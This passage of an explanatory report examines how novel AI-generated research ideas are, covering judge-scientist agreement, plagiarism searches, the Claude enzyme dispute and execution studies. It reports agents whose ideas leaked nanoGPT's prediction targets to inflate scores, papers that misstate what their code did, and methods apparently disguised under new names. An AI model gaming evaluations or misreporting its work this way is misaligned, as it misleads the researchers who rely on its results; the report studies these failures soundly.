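The survey supports only part of the 2024 pattern. Hypotheses further from a scientist's own seemed more novel but less feasible and less likely to be true, a trade-off that the earlier study suggested but did not establish. The survey can't confirm that model ideas are more novel than human ones, because the scientists rated no human ideas. It also defined novelty differently, as adding something beyond the puzzle and background given to the model, so a hypothesis that was already in the wider literature could still score well.

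### Automated evaluators against the same ratings

Bao and colleagues had enough expert ratings to also test whether automated evaluators agree with scientists. Three model judges used the same scale as the scientists, but none of the judges' ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality. The models' ratings clustered around the upper middle of the scale. The team then counted how often each evaluator agreed with a scientist about which of two hypotheses was more novel, using 5,000 pairs on which the scientist had a preference.

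| Evaluator | Rating each hypothesis separately | Comparing the two directly |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research, with web search | 43% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 53% |
| Best general-purpose reward model | 51% | – |
| Model trained on scientists' ratings | 60% to 69%, by field | – |

The judges fall below 50% in the first column mainly because they often rated both hypotheses the same, and a tie can never match a preference. Novelty scores based on embedding distance, unusual word sequences or perplexity were all near chance.

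The trained model is Qwen3-14B, an open model that learned from the scientists' own preferences. Bao and colleagues compare it with conference reviewers, who agree about which of two papers is better 61.0% of the time. They conclude that only their model exceeds this level, but reviewers' agreement about whole papers is only a rough benchmark for rating short hypotheses. The web-searching judge also reaches 61% for novelty when it compares hypotheses directly, so the gain from training is smaller than the first column suggests. However, the judges' choices in direct comparisons changed when the team reworded the question.

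The hospital could train a similar evaluator on its radiologists' ratings. If it then used the evaluator's scores as the reward, the agent would learn the radiologists' taste, including any preference for ideas like their own.

### The ideas as a whole

A reviewer who reads one proposal at a time can't tell whether an agent keeps making the same kind of proposal. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, therefore compared whole collections. They took 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and the natural-sciences journal *Nature Communications*, and had a model extract each paper's idea. For each paper, they also identified four to eight earlier works that probably inspired it. Nine models each read the titles and abstracts of those works and proposed an idea.

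Another model call labelled every idea by the gap that motivates it and by the type of method it uses, with seven categories for each. The biggest difference between human and model ideas was in "bridging" ideas, which are motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work. These made up 12.1% of human ideas and between 47.1% and 64.2% of each model's. Methods that mainly merge or unify existing approaches made up 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. At the models' bridging rates, between 141 and 193 of the hospital's 300 proposals would be bridging ideas, compared with about 36 if people had written them.

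Chen and colleagues measure how evenly ideas spread over the categories with normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 7}\sum_{c=1}^{7} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of ideas in category $c$. The result is 1 if all seven categories are equally common and 0 if every idea falls into one. For motivations, the human ideas scored 0.926 and the models' ideas scored 0.550 to 0.758. These scores are equivalent to an even spread over about six categories for the human ideas and three or four for the models'.

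The task probably encouraged bridging, because each model received a handful of papers and was asked to find gaps across them, and connecting the papers is an obvious response. The team found the same preference with other prompts and with summaries of the full papers, but the models still started from a small set of papers. Hindsight may also have affected the human-written ideas, because a project that began by combining two methods could be published as an explanation of why one of them fails.

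More reasoning made the models' ideas less varied by this measure. Chen and colleagues found that turning on reasoning mode raised the share of bridging ideas from 49.7% to 71.1% in a small Qwen model and from 52.2% to 59.1% in a DeepSeek model. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models cover a wider range of hypotheses than other models. Both results can be true, because Bao's survey measured the spread of hypotheses in embedding space, where bridges between different subjects lie far apart. The survey also compared different models, which isolates the effect of reasoning less well than switching it on and off in the same model.

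Bridging can be more than superficial recombination. The labelling model also flagged ideas that merely stitched earlier work together. It flagged at most 1.2% of the ideas from seven of the nine models, but 13.7% and 20.6% of those from the two Qwen models. It read only the proposals and the titles of the earlier works, so it may have missed some cases.

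## Expert searches for the sources of model-written ideas

A reviewer's novelty score for a proposal doesn't show whether the idea is new or the reviewer missed its source, so Gupta and Pruthi told experts to assume that each document had a source in earlier work and to look for it. Anyone can compare a paper that an expert names with the document, but a failed search is much harder to interpret, because the idea may be new or the expert may have stopped too soon.

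### The search and its results

The 13 experts came from five universities and two industrial laboratories, and nine of them were PhD students or recent graduates. Between them they examined 50 documents:

- 36 new proposals, which Gupta and Pruthi generated with the pipeline of Si and colleagues. The 12 topics matched the experts' own specialities. There were five proposals per topic, and the expert chose three of them.
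- Four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples.
- Ten papers that the makers of The AI Scientist had published as examples.

The new proposals were generated from 500 seed ideas per topic instead of 4,000 to save money. The novelty filter was the same as in the original pipeline, so every new proposal had already passed it.

Gupta and Pruthi instructed the experts to approach the task with the mindset "I am suspicious of LLMs being able to generate novel research". The experts were asked to focus on the proposed method and count only papers available by April 2024, the training data cutoff for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They scored each document from 1 to 5 for similarity to earlier work. When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the source paper's authors and adjusted the score based on their reply.

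| Score | Meaning | Documents, all claims | Documents checked by source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches existing methods one to one, in one or two closely related papers | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | A large part of the method mixes two or three earlier works | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Decent similarity, but no exact match with a few papers | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 | 0 |

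Source authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 documents (24%). The total is 18 documents (36%) if it includes scores that Gupta and Pruthi could not confirm because they could not reach the source authors.

Gupta and Pruthi count both scores as plagiarism, but the difference matters to someone choosing ideas to test. Seven documents (14%) matched existing methods one to one. If one of the hospital's proposals were like this, the hospital could read the published results instead of paying for a test. The other five (10%) combined parts of two or three works. Perhaps nobody has tried those combinations, and a score of 4 doesn't show whether there was a good reason for them. The 14% is therefore the better estimate of how many ideas were old. The two scores overlap slightly, since a document with two source papers could get either.

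None of these documents credited their sources, partly because the proposal template has no section for related work. The omission matters a great deal for academic honesty but doesn't affect whether the ideas are new. Asking for references may not help much, since the models typically cited a few well-known papers when Gupta and Pruthi tried it.

### A method under another name

One of the documents that scored 5 was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", which Si and colleagues had published as an example. It proposes a way to estimate how uncertain a language model is about its answers. The expert traced it to *Generating with Confidence* (2023) by Lin, Trivedi and Sun, which does this for black-box models, whose inner workings the user can't see. The paper's authors confirmed the match.

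A common way to estimate uncertainty from the outside is to ask a model the same question several times and see how well the answers agree. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives three answers. The first and second have a similarity of 0.9, the first and third 0.2, and the second and third 0.1. A weighted adjacency matrix records these values in a square table, where the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the strength of the link between answers $i$ and $j$:

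$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.9 & 0.2 \\ 0.9 & 0 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows add up to 1.1, 1.0 and 0.3, so the third answer is the odd one out. A graph of three points joined by lines of strength 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 contains the same information as the matrix.

The proposal's "resonance graph" is called a "weighted adjacency matrix", the standard term, in the 2023 paper. Gupta and Pruthi found that the proposal's other components also correspond to specific sections of the paper, but are renamed and rearranged. Because of this obscure framing, someone who searched for "resonance" would probably not find the paper, but someone who worked out what the graph contained could recognise it.

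Gupta and Pruthi report that the reviewers in the earlier rating study did not notice the match. They think this is because the reviewers were judging novelty and feasibility, not looking for sources. That is plausible, but it may also be that none of the reviewers knew the 2023 paper, in which case they might not have found it in half an hour even if they had been looking. Researchers could test the two explanations by randomly assigning experts to two groups, giving both groups the same documents, and asking only one to search for sources.

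### How much the 24% can bear

The instructions encouraged the experts to overreport plagiarism. They stated the study's hypothesis, included two worked examples of how to document plagiarism, and asked for cases with a score of at least 4. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias, and the source authors' answers show that it was real. When the source authors checked 18 documents that experts had scored 4 or 5, a third of the accusations did not hold up, with six documents ending up with a 2 or 3.

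These rejections make the other 12 claims more credible, because authors know their own methods best and have some interest in being credited, yet they rejected a third of the claims. They also mean that the 36% is probably too high. If two thirds of the six unchecked claims are right, the total is 16 documents, or 32%. The published counts would also fit a less favourable reading, in which the 36% comes from the experts' first scores and includes the six claims that authors rejected.

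The sample is also small. If the 50 documents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 37% for both scores together, and from about 7% to 26% for one-to-one matches. But the sample was not random, because Gupta and Pruthi recruited experts through their own professional networks. The experts may also have chosen the three proposals whose sources they already suspected. In the worst case, they chose every copied proposal, and the rate of confirmed copying among the new proposals would be 7 of the 60 generated (12%), not 7 of the 36 examined (19%).

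Five of the 14 published examples were confirmed cases of copying, a higher rate than among the new proposals, though chance could explain the difference. The two teams had chosen these examples to show the public, and their selection evidently did not keep copied work out.

More seriously, nobody searched human-written proposals in the same way. People also propose things that already exist, as two of the human submissions to the rating study apparently did. Without a human rate, we can't tell from the 24% whether agents repeat earlier work more than researchers do. If the human rate were 12%, a study would need about 160 documents of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to hide whether a person or a model wrote each document. This is difficult because even a simple classifier that Gupta and Pruthi trained on the words in titles distinguished model-written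 proposals from human-written papers 94.2% of the time.

The lack of a comparable rate for human ideas also limits what the search implies for the blind ratings. The agent's novelty lead would disappear if raters had missed sources for 15 percentage points more of its ideas than of the human ideas. The search found one-to-one matches in 14% of documents, which comes close to that gap only if no human idea had a hidden source, and some probably did. The search therefore weakens the rating result but does not overturn it.

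A match also doesn't show that the model copied. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the new wording could be "adversarial behavior", meaning that the model has learned to disguise existing work. But a model that tends to invent names could also produce this wording if it had partly memorized a method or arrived at it independently. One of the confirmed cases shows how hard it is to tell which happened. "DualDiff", a paper by The AI Scientist, combines two diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Its mechanism for weighting the two is identical to one in *Switch Diffusion Transformer*, and its "diversity loss" closely resembles that paper's "diffusion prior loss". The earlier paper came out in March 2024, a month before the experts' cutoff, so the model that wrote "DualDiff" may never have seen it.

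The hospital should reject an old idea whether the agent took it from a paper or reached it independently. The difference matters more to a designer. If the source was among the papers that the agent read before writing, the designer can compare each proposal with those papers. If the agent reached the method independently, it may be good at finding publishable ideas, and its only fault may be that others published them first.

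The study would also have missed cases for other reasons. The experts had limited time, and Gupta and Pruthi regard their result as a probable lower bound. The instructions recommended OpenScholar for finding sources, but when the researchers ran the confirmed cases through it, it suggested the true source only once, so the experts must have relied heavily on what they already knew. If they found two thirds of the sources, a measured rate of 24% would mean a true rate of 36%.

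The 36 new proposals had all passed the filter, so they give a rough estimate of how many copies it misses. Four of them (11%) were confirmed one-to-one matches with an existing method. The filter removes about 1% of proposals, so out of 100 it would reject one and pass about 11 that match an existing method. Even if the rejected proposal was always a copy, the filter would catch only about one copy in 12. Four cases are very few, but if the true share of copies were as low as 4%, the filter would still catch only about a fifth of them. In the tests with deliberate copies, the same model caught about half when it had to search for the source, so unintended copies may be harder to catch than deliberate ones.

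### Familiar names that still passed

An unfamiliar name can't explain every failure. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the template-based version of The AI Scientist on ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. They supplied two seed ideas, and the system generated ten more using GPT-4o. Its novelty check labelled all 12 as novel.

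One of these ideas was micro-batching, the known technique mentioned earlier. Beel and colleagues also list adaptive learning rates, hybrid matrix factorisation and e-fold cross-validation as known. E-fold cross-validation saves energy by varying the number of rounds used to test a model. It was one of the seed ideas, and Semantic Scholar already held papers on it under that exact name, but the finished manuscript did not cite them. Searching for the idea's title should have found them, so the language model probably wrote poor queries or misjudged the results.

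The researchers blame keyword matching without deeper synthesis of the literature. This explanation fits the case of micro-batching better than that of e-fold cross-validation, where the keywords were right. They also concede that some of the ideas may be new within recommender systems.

This was a small test, with one topic, one dataset and one template. In earlier trials, the check had occasionally rejected an idea, so it did not approve everything automatically. *AI Scientist in Practice* (Papoyan, 2025) repeated the process with eight full runs and again reported incorrect novelty assessments, including for micro-batching. Papoyan was a student at the University of Siegen, where Beel and Baumgart work, so this is not a fully independent replication.

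In the later audit, the same check caught every disguised proposal, but it used a newer judge, and the source was always in a small pool. The check can still approve a textbook technique when it has to search for the source itself.

### Work that nobody has published

Even a perfect literature search would miss unpublished work, as a dispute that began in September 2026 illustrates. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

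About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) reports that one agent found such an enzyme in jumbo phages, a group of viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene was next to a partner gene and a long series of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. The researchers call these enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs. Their function is still unknown, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

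To check for novelty, Claude searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions before the candidate went to Anthropic's scientists, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. The claim of novelty was fairly narrow. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, notes that the enzyme was already known from a jumbo phage, and that the repeats and the additional protein were new.

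Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), first published in *The New York Times*, gives both sides. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his group found the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group had not published its findings, but Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with Claude while using it for his work. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them.

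Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work" describing the system. It also said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.

In a CNN report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre said he could not prove that Anthropic had taken his work. He considered it more plausible that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

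The evidence on how Claude reached the result is mixed. Mestre points out that the systems are rare, that their repeats are hard to distinguish from random sequences, and that both groups drew on the same 2022 experiment. But the data from that experiment were available to others, and two groups interested in the same enzymes might well both use them. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats while it examined the DNA directly. This supports Anthropic's account, but the company produced the analysis itself, and the transcripts can't rule out that training data influenced what Claude found interesting. Independent discovery is also plausible, since Anthropic's chief executive said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted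 by Claude model*.

Both sides could be right about novelty, because Anthropic compared the system with published work and Mestre compared it with what his group knew. A research agent can normally check only published work, so a "novel" verdict means at most that the idea is absent from the records it searched. Searching other kinds of records would help somewhat. In 2023, a company that Mestre had advised filed a patent covering the enzymes, so a patent search might have led to them, though not necessarily to the repeats.

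Experts can know about work that won't appear in a database search for another year or more. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the newspaper that he had been discussing these systems with Mestre for years and that "many of us know about" them. Before spending money on a proposal, the hospital could ask a few specialists whether anyone is already working on it, though they may not be free to say and won't know of every project.

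## What happened when the ideas were carried out

A literature search can show that an idea is old, but finding out whether a new idea works requires testing it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers test ideas from the 2024 rating study, in which reviewers had found an agent's proposals more novel than those of human researchers.

### The execution study

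The team recruited 66 people, and 43 of them finished. Each person named the topics they wanted to work on, and the team gave them a random idea from those topics without saying whether a person or the agent had written it. Nineteen people carried out a human idea and 24 carried out one of the agent's. They had three months, earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, and spent 103 hours on average. Each handed in their code and a paper of at least four pages.

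Participants could change experimental details, such as the datasets or the baselines (existing methods used for comparison), but not the proposed method. The team checked every change. Human ideas needed 2.9 changes on average and the agent's ideas 3.1. The team ended and excluded one further project because its proposal was so vague that the participant had to invent the method.

Fifty-eight reviewers then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. They scored the projects from 1 to 10 on a form much like the one in the rating study. The table compares these scores with the ones the same ideas received as proposals.

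| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after | Extra fall for the agent's ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

After the ideas were carried out, the average novelty score fell by about 1.05 points for the agent's ideas and by 0.01 for the human ideas. Scores for the agent's ideas fell more on all four qualities, and the difference was statistically significant each time. The agent's ideas also had lower final scores on all four, but none of those differences was significant when each idea was treated as one data point.

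These two results are compatible because the extra fall in novelty is the sum of the agent's lead before the experiments (0.87 points) and its deficit afterwards (0.17 points), so most of it is the loss of that lead. The study is good evidence that the lead didn't last, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the agent's novelty score after the experiments that runs from about 0.8 points below the human ideas to about 0.5 points above them.

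Si and colleagues also repeated the comparison, counting each review as a separate data point. The human ideas then scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, though still not on novelty. But this test overstates the strength of the evidence, because the four or five reviews of a project aren't independent.

### Why the scores fell

Reviewers of a proposal often have to assume the method will work. One reviewer in the rating study said an idea would be exciting if experiments showed significant improvements. After the experiments, almost all reviewers took the results into account, and they also found practical faults. "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. "Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting" compared its method only with the simplest baselines, and "Adaptive Contextual Pruning" needed a lot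 of computation.

The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because testing an idea doesn't change how new it is. Reviewers may see more easily from a finished paper how close a method is to existing ones. Poor results may also have lowered the novelty scores, as ratings of novelty and quality were hard to separate at ICLR too. The human ideas fit this second explanation, since neither their effectiveness scores nor their novelty scores changed much. So the fall doesn't by itself show that the agent's ideas were less new than reviewers had thought.

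Some of the agent's proposals included more than anyone could deliver in three months. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate the outputs, which was a major reason for its high excitement scores. The participant replaced them with a model judge, which a reviewer then criticised. Six of the agent's ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, and none of the human ideas did. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores of the agent's ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

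The people carrying out the ideas could also have affected the results. Reviewers gave the human and agent projects almost the same scores for faithfulness to the original idea (6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for the agent's) and identical scores for code quality. But participants spent an average of 94 hours on each of the agent's ideas and 113 on each human one. Less work may have led to weaker papers, or people may have had less to do because the method was clearly failing.

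Dropouts are another concern, since a third of the recruits never finished. All of them left for personal reasons, except the participant with the vague proposal, but people give up more easily on a project that is going badly. If those assigned the agent's worst ideas dropped out more often, the study understates the fall.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move toward the average when measured again, may explain part of why the agent's ideas fell further than the human ones. The team did not choose which ideas to carry out by their ratings, which limits this effect, but the chosen ideas' scores still differed somewhat from the average. The agent's chosen ideas had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all its ideas in the rating study. The human ones had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.13. If luck caused both differences,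 it accounts for about 0.8 of the agent's 1.83-point extra fall in effectiveness. It explains almost none of the fall in novelty, because the chosen ideas in both groups had typical novelty scores.

A ranker or a researcher had also picked the agent's ideas from a large pool, which favours overrated proposals. The human ideas were not selected this way. Different people reviewed the ideas, so the selection would have raised the scores before execution only if the reviewers shared the ranker's or researcher's errors. Selecting human ideas in the same way and checking whether their scores also fall after execution would show how much this matters.

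Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, which may be the most useful result for the hospital. For the agent's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, though with 24 ideas that could be chance, and noisy scores weaken any correlation. Still, the hospital would be unwise to use its five tests on the proposals that people find most exciting to read.

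Model judges can also overrate untested ideas. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) gave a judge 26 pairs of ideas, each with the version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. When the judge read only the final text, it rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs. Letting it search the literature did not prevent this.

Like the rating study, the execution study covers only prompting ideas and a 2024 agent. Some of the agent's ideas did reasonably well. Reviewers gave "Adaptive Contextual Pruning" an overall score of 5.0 despite its cost, compared with an average of 3.97 for human ideas.

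### Papers written by agents

A much larger comparison from late 2026 covers papers in which agents also ran the experiments. Over 12 weeks, agents from 35 laboratories published 936 studies on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. The agents covered a similar range of topics, but without human direction they clustered around small open models and incremental variants of benchmarks.

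The 20% figure may slightly understate the agents' originality. A careful check of someone else's claim introduces no new method, concept or setting, however useful it is, and the agents reported negative findings as often as positive ones. Human researchers have a strong incentive to present a new method, which could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of a difference this large.

Two model judges also rated 202 of the agents' papers and comparable human preprints without being told which were which. The Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives their average scores out of 10.

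| Quality | Human papers | Agents' papers |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 7.45 | 7.05 |
| Significance | 7.34 | 7.04 |
| Experimental rigour | 7.00 | 9.02 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 7.23 | 9.32 |

This seems to contradict RQ-Bench, where the model judges tended to prefer GPT-5.5's research questions to the authors'. But those judges read a single question, the best of five, and could rate it only by how it sounded. The judges here read finished papers, where it is much easier to see that an experiment is a small variation on a known benchmark.

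So model judges don't always prefer what models write. They may still have rated the agents too highly on novelty. A gap of 0.4 points looks small compared with 89% versus 20%, and model judges tend to cluster their ratings in the upper middle of the scale. The published accounts of the 936 papers include no expert ratings like those in RQ-Bench, so the true size of the novelty gap is uncertain.

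The agents' high marks for rigour are more doubtful. CafeF's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that following up important criticisms by rerunning the code and checking the data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. These cases had already attracted criticism, so the error rate among all 936 papers may be much lower. But a judge that reads only the manuscript can't see a bug in the code. CafeF adds that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, and that nobody has fully verified those reports.

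Experts judged agents' work much more harshly in a small test with stronger controls. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers and six days to answer them. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers. The agents could not have looked up the answers, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same questions.

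Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, and each spent less than half of its $3,000 budget for model calls. Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an agent had written each one and may have preferred their own approach.

The main problem was apparently how the agents tested their ideas, not the ideas themselves. The reviewers found some of the ideas impressive, but the agents tested these on poor or synthetic data and quickly abandoned them. An agent that tests its ideas badly can therefore throw away good ones, much as an overly strict novelty check does.

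### Human selection in claims of success

The best-known success of a research agent is The AI Scientist's workshop paper. The workshop's reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI but not which ones. One of the team's three manuscripts received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45%. The team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, and the organisers said they would otherwise in all likelihood have accepted it. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance.

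*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* gives the workshop's acceptance rate as 70%. At that rate, three papers of average quality would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³). The result therefore shows only that the system can write an ordinary workshop paper, though that was an achievement in 2025. Researchers on the team similarly judged that one of the three papers was good enough for a workshop and none was good enough for the main conference.

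The team filtered the outputs by hand, so the three manuscripts also don't show how good the system's typical output is. The team correctly points out that the same papers would have appeared without this filtering, alongside others and at greater cost. But the hospital would have to pay for those others and find the good one among them.

The team built an automated reviewer that could in principle do this sorting. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%, the same as human reviewers achieved in an earlier NeurIPS experiment. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, whereas the human reviewers accepted only 17%. This matters a lot when most papers are weak. If 10 of an agent's 100 papers deserved acceptance, the automated reviewer would accept about 8 of those and 47 of the other 90, so about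 85% of the papers it accepted would be poor.

*Agent Laboratory* (2025) found that automated reviewers were similarly lenient toward its own agent's papers, giving them an average of 6.1 out of 10, compared with 3.8 from human reviewers.

One remedy for selective reporting is to report every run. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) does this for five runs of a system that chooses its own research questions. All five produced a finished paper. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near workshop level, but their judgments are another source of error.

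Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) are unusually open in *CodeScientist* about where people helped. They gave their system 57 papers on agents and virtual environments, and ten short examples of working code. A model proposes ideas from two randomly chosen papers and summaries of the code. They included the code because nearly all the ideas from an early version were too complex or open-ended for the system to carry out. A researcher picked 50 of the resulting ideas and could add a few sentences of advice to each.

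The system tried each idea five times because its code and results varied between attempts. It reported 19 discoveries. Experts reviewed these as they would conference papers, and the team also read the code and tried to replicate the results. After these checks, six discoveries qualified as at least minimally sound and incrementally novel. Without the researchers' advice, about a third fewer would have qualified.

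The 250 attempts cost an average of $4.23 each, or about $176 per surviving discovery. That is cheap, but it excludes the experts' time, which probably cost more. The success rate of six out of 50 is for ideas a researcher had already picked, so the rate for the system's unfiltered ideas may well be lower. Jansen and colleagues warn that the papers their system writes can differ greatly from what its code does, so a reviewer with only the paper would have missed some of the failures.

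### Rewards based on experimental results

If proposals and papers can both mislead a judge, a designer can instead reward the agent for experimental results. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* tests this on two machine learning problems. In one, the agent proposes improvements to GRPO for training a small model on mathematics, and the score is the model's accuracy. In the other, it proposes ways to speed up the training of nanoGPT, a small language model, and the score is one divided by the model's prediction error after 25 minutes of training.

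For each idea, the system works as follows:

1. A coding model writes ten versions of the necessary changes to the starting program, and gets up to two chances to repair any version that doesn't fit.
2. The system takes the first version that fits and runs the experiment.
3. The agent receives the score, or 0 if the experiment fails.

The team used these scores in two ways, one of which was an evolutionary search. The model stayed the same, but its prompt included earlier ideas and their results. At first, half of the new ideas were variations on earlier successes and half were meant to be completely different. The share of variations then grew. Within ten rounds, the best ideas clearly beat the starting programs.

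| Task | Starting program | Best idea from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time to reach a set error | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics came from a student in a Stanford course, and the human result for training time came from a public competition in which people built on one another's work.

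The idea that worked best in mathematics removed two components of GRPO, which left a simpler and older method, and then tuned the settings carefully. A novelty filter might well have rejected it before anyone tested it. Other ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the agent had no access to the literature. The team did not assess novelty, but these cases show that rewarding results can favour both old and new ideas.

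The team also used the scores as a reward in reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-30B as the agent. The average score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the mathematics task, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the nanoGPT task. The best score in each round, which is the score that matters when the goal is to find one method that works, showed no clear upward trend on either task.

Training raised the average mathematics score from 0.253 to 0.343. This was still below the unchanged program's 0.480 because failed experiments count as 0. Much of the improvement may simply have come from fewer failed experiments. If every idea that ran had scored the same as the unchanged program, the rise would mean that the share of working ideas grew from 53% to 71%.

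The ideas also became much less varied. At the start of the nanoGPT training, 51 of 128 ideas were one of two common changes, which either replaced one standard normalisation method with another or averaged the model's parameters over time. By the end, 119 of 128 were. The reason is easy to see from the expected reward. If an idea runs with probability $q$ and scores $a$ when it runs, then

$$\text{expected reward} = q \times a$$

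Suppose a safe idea runs 90% of the time and reaches an accuracy of 0.50, while an ambitious one runs 30% of the time and reaches 0.65. The expected reward is 0.45 for the safe idea and about 0.20 for the ambitious one, so training favours the safe idea even though the ambitious one would be the better discovery. In the experiment, ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, which supports this account and would also explain why the model's reasoning got shorter. The extra rewards for length and diversity brought no clear gains early on, so the team stopped those runs.

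The search avoids part of this problem because it can keep a single excellent result and build on it, however many other ideas fail. Even so, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while the other two models levelled off early.

Such rewards take a lot of computing time, even for small models that train quickly. Each nanoGPT experiment used eight graphics processors for 25 minutes, so a round of 128 ideas took up to about 430 processor-hours and all 68 rounds up to about 29,000. The hospital can pay for five tests, and the same schedule would require 8,704.

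Scoring ideas by experiment can also reward the wrong thing. During development, the agent's ideas several times gave nanoGPT access to the words it was supposed to predict, which would have earned a useless model excellent scores. The team fixed this by changing how it evaluated the models and locking the evaluation settings. It didn't test whether the winning ideas also work on larger models or other data, so some of them may suit only these two small problems. A promising idea that the coding model can't implement also gets 0, the same as a bad one. This probably affects the most unfamiliar ideas most, because the coding model was trained on the fewest similar examples.
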